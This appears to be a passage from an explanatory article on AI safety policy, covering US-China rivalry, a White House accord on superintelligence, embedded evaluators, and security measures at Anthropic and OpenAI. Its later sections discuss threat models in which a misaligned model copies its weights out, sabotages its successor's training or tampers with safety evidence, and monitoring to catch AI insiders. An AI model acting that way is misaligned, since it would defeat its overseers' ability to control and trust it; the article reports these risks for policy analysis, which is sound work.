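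National rivalry therefore affects safety margins indirectly, in a way that may not be apparent from the companies' own explanations. A laboratory that cuts its testing to beat another American laboratory is responding to a commercial race, but the federal government has left that race unregulated partly because it wants to beat China. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, arguing that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration had already cut its planned testing window in June after industry leaders warned about China. These decisions are the strongest evidence in the record for the chain of causes the critics describe. But fear of losing to China is not necessarily fear of misuse, and officials who dislike regulation for other reasons may find China a convenient argument.

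The administration's alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of their boards to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei says it called for steps similar to his own proposal for embedded evaluators, who are outside experts working inside a company with an employee's access. The accord would not stop a company from cutting its safety testing, though an auditor could make the cut harder to hide.

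Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI promised to match it. According to thezvi, the companies were letting evaluators in by the time of Amodei's second essay, but without the full access of an employee, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property.

Under Amodei's plan, Washington would also restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft and copying, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times therefore called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A proposal to slow down can look hostile to a rival if it includes measures that would slow the rival more.

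### Does security against misuse also prevent misalignment?

Some security measures protect against both human attackers and misaligned AI. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, mainly to stop hackers from stealing the weights. A model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer would face the same barriers. The company has also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, some of which a misaligned AI might have exploited. OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet because of what its agents had done, which should also make life harder for human intruders.

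Monitoring perhaps has the widest use. Anthropic plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. The same search would cover training data that could give a model unintended values.

Protecting a model's weights does much less to prevent harm from a model that stays inside the company. In its policy, Anthropic treats sabotage as most likely, in the near term, inside the large AI companies, where a model could tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence people use to judge its safety. In May 2025 the company exempted itself from protecting its models against sophisticated insiders. It said this was partly because the dangers it associated with automated AI research generally came from sabotage by the AI, which doesn't require stealing the weights.

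Limits on customers, such as the June export order, have the same weakness. Sambad English also reports that Anthropic decided to restrict one model's internal use while testing continued. That restriction addresses the weakness more directly than a delayed release would.

Secrecy can even reduce the number of people able to notice misalignment. Anthropic used to share complete, unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Since July it has had to limit them to 200 employees, while the rest get versions with a few passages removed. The company attributed the change to its rapid growth and the sensitivity of some of the information. It says some of what it now withholds may be material to its assessment of the risks.
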